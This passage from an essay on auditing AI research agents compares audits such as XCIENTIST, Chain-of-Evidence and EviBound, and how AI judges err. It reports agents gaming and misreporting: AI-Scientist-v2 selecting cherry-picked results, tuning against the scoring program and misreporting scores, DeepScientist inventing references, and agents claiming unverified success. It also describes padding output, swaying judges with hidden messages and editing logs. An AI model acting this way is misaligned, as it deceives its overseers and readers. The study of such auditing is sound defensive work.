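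The last fault affects marks because the best result from many attempts is weaker evidence than the same result from a single attempt. Luo and colleagues tested how AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, chooses which experiment to report. They gave it five candidates and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system chose that candidate 49% of the time, but never when the test scores agreed with the training and validation results. A paper based on that choice could look the same as one that reported a single planned experiment.

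They then asked a language model to detect the faults, using 200 examples of each kind, half of them faulty. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

That is a big improvement, but the model still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound examples. If one paper in ten had a given fault, the model would flag about 8 of the 10 faulty papers in a set of 100, along with 27 of the 90 sound ones. More than three quarters of the papers it flagged would be sound. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models would probably do better, but no model can find a discarded experiment in a paper that doesn't mention it.

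Outsiders often can't get these records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### The XCIENTIST audit

XCIENTIST is a research system that keeps links between source passages, ideas, code, experiments and conclusions. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared its records with those of three other systems on three computing tasks. They checked whether sources supported the ideas attributed to them, whether the code that ran matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions.

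An early XCIENTIST design shows why the second check matters. The system was supposed to improve an existing traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions, but its first version replaced the model, so a good score would have been evidence about the replacement rather than the corrections.

Wang and colleagues define *claim drift* as an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and the evidence attributed to it. But their published rate also includes claims that they couldn't verify:

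claim drift rate = (confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims) ÷ all claims checked.

XCIENTIST's rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across the nine combinations of task and check, and was lower than every other system's in all nine. The table sums the published counts, which are of records rather than separate claims because a claim can appear under more than one check. The last column adds the mismatches that a language model found when it searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable records.

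| System | Records | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches after wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) |

XCIENTIST and EvoScientist were almost equal at first on confirmed mismatches alone. XCIENTIST's large advantage came from better record-keeping, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The wider search then found proportionally more mismatches in the other systems, so poor record-keeping had been hiding some real errors. But it also found support for 135 of the 198 unverifiable records, so it is misleading to read the headline rate as a rate of false or exaggerated claims.

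Human reviewers checked 20 of the records and kept the automated label on 14. They changed the other six to "supported", five of them because the reviewers had recovered missing run records. Since the reviewers could look at more evidence than the automated judge, 14 out of 20 doesn't measure how often two judges agree on the same evidence.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, give another reason not to treat "unverified" as "false". They labelled 256 numbers in papers by AI research agents and built software that traces a number to the experiment it supposedly came from. The software certified 85 numbers, and human annotators judged 78 of those traceable. But most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable too (57% in one sample and 72% in the other).

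About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. For the SOD2 result, the auditor has to confirm that −0.231 is the estimate for SOD2 and T1, not just that it appears in a results file.

### The Chain-of-Evidence audit

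Researchers at Google Cloud proposed a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires recorded steps linking every claim to a source. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers against it, 15 from each of five systems. They reran each paper's code to see whether it reproduced the paper's score, looked for solutions that broke the task's rules, searched academic databases for every reference, and compared the described method with the code. They left one task out of the score check because its results depend on hardware.

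| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

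No single check would have caught both systems' errors. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores were reproducible, but it invented a fifth of its references. AI-Scientist-v2 invented no references but often reported a better score than its final code achieved. In one paper, it reported 25.39, a score from a different experiment, for a solution that scored 22.79.

ScientistOne's lead is less impressive than it looks because the same team designed the system, the standard and the audit. Meng and colleagues caution against comparing AI-Scientist-v2 with the others on task rules and method descriptions, because its design was a poor fit for the benchmark. People checked every flagged result on scores, rules and references, so those counts are more trustworthy than a language model's verdicts alone.

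Chain-of-Evidence requires conclusions to follow from their supporting claims, but none of the four checks tests this directly, even though conclusions are where conjecture is most likely. Some ScientistOne papers called a solution "near-optimal" without enough support, and ScientistOne's own claim checker didn't fully catch such language. A paper could pass all four checks and still present its explanation of a result as established fact.

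While drafting, ScientistOne tags each factual claim with the log line, score or citation behind it, but it strips these tags from the final paper. Keeping even a short version, such as "from our experiment" or "our interpretation", would help readers see what each claim is based on.

### Coverage, soundness and gates

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose measures for how well a report's claims connect to evidence. The main two are:

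*provenance coverage* = claims with a complete path to a source ÷ all claims

*provenance soundness* = citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations

Software decides whether a source supports a claim by estimating how strongly the source implies the claim and applying a threshold. In one example, a report makes three claims with four citations. Only one claim has a complete path to its sources, so coverage is 0.33, and only one citation supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. A report needs both coverage and soundness, because a real paper on the right subject may not support the sentence that cites it.

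They also propose measuring what share of the conflicts between sources a report discloses, and how many minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. Disclosing conflicts is especially useful for conjectures, because a report on the gut origin of Parkinson's could cite only supportive studies, describe each one accurately, and still make a contested idea look settled.

Other designers block unsupported claims before they reach a report. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes a system with two gates. Before an experiment runs, the *approval gate* checks that the plan specifies what evidence would count as success. Afterwards, the *verification gate* queries a separate experiment-tracking program. A claim passes only if the program has a record of the run, the run finished, and the required files exist. The gate also checks the numerical results if the plan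 requires it.

Chen tried the system on eight small machine-learning tasks. With careful prompts but no gates, the AI agents reported success on all eight and had verifiable evidence for none. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth.

Chen also reports a 25% hallucination rate for a version with only the verification gate and concludes that both gates are necessary, but the results support that conclusion only weakly. The verification gate had rejected the claim in both cases counted as hallucinations. The approval gate would have saved computing time by catching the problems earlier, but it wasn't needed to keep either false claim out of the report. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether this version verified five tasks or six, and each version attempted each task only once.

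EviBound's rule protects well against a system falsely reporting that it trained a model, but it is much less useful for checking interpretations. The SOD2 analysis would pass because the run finished and the files exist, and the heading that calls SOD2 a "driver" of fibrosis might pass too.

### Few audits check whether conjectures are labelled

All of these audits check whether claims have evidence, which is at most half of the problem. Wang and colleagues' audit requires experiments to support a claim's certainty as well as its content, so an unmarked conjecture can count as drift. But the audit excludes hypotheses and plans. A system would rightly improve its score by relabelling a weak claim as a hypothesis, but relabelling a well-supported finding that way wouldn't lower its score. If the system called everything a hypothesis, the audit would have nothing to check.

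Coverage and soundness can even penalise good marking. No source supports the statement that a bacterial enzyme triggers Parkinson's, so including it lowers coverage even if the system clearly says it is only worth testing. A system trained to raise its coverage would learn to drop such ideas, or to cite papers about other gut enzymes as support. Applying EviBound's rule to every statement would block all untested hypotheses.

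Simion's view that a conjecture about *p* is an assertion about the evidence for *p* suggests a remedy. The auditor can check that assertion instead of *p* itself:

| Mark | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Claim | The evidence is enough to state *p* as true. |
| Conjecture | There is real evidence for *p*, and it falls short. |
| Hypothesis for testing | A test exists and is worth its cost. If the report says that nobody has tested *p*, a search record supports this. |

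With these checks, a correctly marked hypothesis can pass, and a finding marked as conjecture fails if its evidence is strong enough to support a claim. EviBound's rule could then become "no statement passes without a record that fits its mark".

*Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a small audit of labels in a system that writes research ideas from terms in a set of documents. If certain terms appear in three or fewer documents, the system may present them "only as a limited-source hypothesis" and must name the source. It also must not introduce unsupported mechanisms or performance figures as facts. The audit applied this checklist to two outputs, which shows that such a check is possible but not how often systems would pass it. Counting documents is also a crude rule, since one large trial can be better evidence than ten speculative reviews.

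### When judges disagree

The audit's error rates are only as reliable as its judges. Researchers often report agreement between judges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators agreed well on which sentences contained claims (0.80) but much less on the predicate (0.46), the part that relates the subject to the object. That is worrying for an audit of marks, because the difference between "is associated with" and "reduces" lies in the predicate.

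Annotators also disagree about what counts as evidence. For *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), pairs of annotators read 30 papers. Their agreement was 0.66 on which sentences were claims but only 0.30 on which were evidence. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since two people can pick different sentences that support the same claim equally well. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures exaggeration by comparing a paper's claims with its own evidence, found similar disagreement among AI annotators, which usually agreed on the core evidence but differed on how much surrounding text to include. An auditor can avoid much of this disagreement by giving every judge the same evidence.

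Even a fairly good judge can make a perfect system look flawed. Suppose a system marks all 40 conjectures and none of the 60 findings, and the judge gets 10% of each group wrong. The judge will call 42 statements conjectures, including 6 findings that the system correctly left unmarked. The system will then seem to have missed 6 of 42 conjectures, or 14%, and to have overmarked 4 of 58 findings, or 7%. The auditor needs to know how often the judge is wrong before blaming the system for these errors.

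Adding more AI judges won't help if they all lean the same way, because errors in one direction don't average out. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and used a panel of language models to decide whether AI reviewers had found them. One researcher checked the panel's decisions on one paper without seeing its verdicts. The researcher and the panel disagreed on five decisions, and in all five the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. With only one human annotator, nobody can be sure who was right.

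Pass rates can also change a lot with the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a different model and setup, twice as many passed an integrity test, although the ranking of the companies behind the agents stayed the same. In the Chain-of-Evidence audit, two of five AI judges flagged a DeepScientist solution that rearranged data in a way Meng and colleagues themselves describe as exploiting the scoring program. The paper still counted as clean because two votes were short of a majority. An auditor should publish the vote split as well as the verdict for statements near the border between conjecture and claim.

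### Judges swayed by wording

AI judges react to the wording they are asked to audit. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that hedges and boosters affected the verdicts of all five models it tested, though the more capable models less so. In a test of how well answers followed instructions, judges tended to prefer neutral wording to boosted wording, so they don't always reward confidence.

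Newer work suggests that the judging procedure also affects how far an assertive tone sways verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers sound more assertive, which shifted verdicts towards that answer by about 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary procedure. The shift was 2 points or less under the most resistant procedure and 8 to 14 points under the least resistant.

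The simplest protection is to remove the marks before judging, along with any boosters. The evidence can also contain persuasive wording. If the judge's evidence for the SOD2 hypothesis includes the Kosmos paper's heading, the judge may repeat the heading's conclusion. Wang and colleagues guard against one form of this problem by checking that a claim's support isn't just the same claim restated elsewhere in the report. Showing judges a study's design and results without its conclusions would be safer still.

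Important statements should also go to human specialists. Li argues that in experimental sciences such as biology and chemistry, scientists should decide the final scope of a claim even if AI generates the proposals. The specialists could also check a random sample of ordinary statements to measure how often the AI judge is wrong.

### Systems that learn the audit

If developers train a system on its audit scores, it may learn to improve the scores without marking any better. AI-Scientist-v2 did something similar in the Chain-of-Evidence study. It could see the program that scored its solutions, and in 10 of 15 runs it imported that program and tuned its solution against it. Meng and colleagues attribute most of these cases to the mismatch between the system and the benchmark rather than to anything adversarial, but a system can exploit a score without planning to cheat.

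A system can easily lower both error rates in the constructed example by padding its output. If it adds 60 textbook facts and leaves them unmarked, its overmarking rate falls from 20% to 10%. If it adds 40 wild ideas and marks them all, its rate of missed conjectures falls from 25% to 12.5%. The marking of the original 100 statements has not improved. An auditor can prevent this by reporting separate rates for the statements that readers are most likely to act on, such as the main results and hypotheses.

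A system could also write its report to sway the judge. Luo and colleagues note that human researchers have already hidden messages in papers to get good reviews from AI, and that AI systems might do the same. Reducing the report to bare statements removes most such messages, but the system may also write the logs that the judge relies on. EviBound uses a separate tracking program, which helps as long as the system can't edit the records afterwards.

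Developers should also keep one set of human judgements out of training. If the system's score from the AI judge keeps rising while its score against the human judgements stays flat, the system has probably learned the AI judge's quirks.

### Auditing what readers remember

An audit of the text can't show whether readers will still remember the marks days later. A delayed recall test would measure this.

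Researchers could give scientists a report with 15 findings and 15 conjectures that the scientists haven't seen before. Each scientist would be randomly assigned a version with explicit marks on each statement, a single disclaimer or no marks. A week later, the scientists would see the statements without any marks or disclaimer, mixed with some new ones. For each statement, they would say whether the report had presented it as a finding or a conjecture, and how likely they think it is to be true.

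Guessing complicates the results, but the earlier model of memory gives a simple correction. If readers remember a share *m* of the labels and guess the rest in the same way for both kinds of statement, then

*m* = share of conjectures remembered as conjecture − share of findings remembered as conjecture.

Suppose readers of the marked version call 70% of the conjectures and 40% of the findings "conjecture". They remember only 30% of the labels, which is the difference between the two rates. A format that gave 60% and 10% would be much better because the difference is 50%, even though readers would recognise fewer of the conjectures.

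Researchers also need the question about truth, because people can remember that an idea was speculative and still believe it. They could also ask the scientists to write a paragraph on the subject from memory, then audit those paragraphs the same way as the original report. This would show whether the scientists had restated conjectures as claims.

Existing experiments offer parts of this design. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested groups of 50 people immediately after an interview about an event and again a week later. A study of marks would be better with separate groups at the two times, since answering questions on the first day could help people remember. The test that Zindulka and colleagues used for the source of ideas could be adapted to ask whether the ideas were conjectures or claims, though nobody seems to have done this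 yet.
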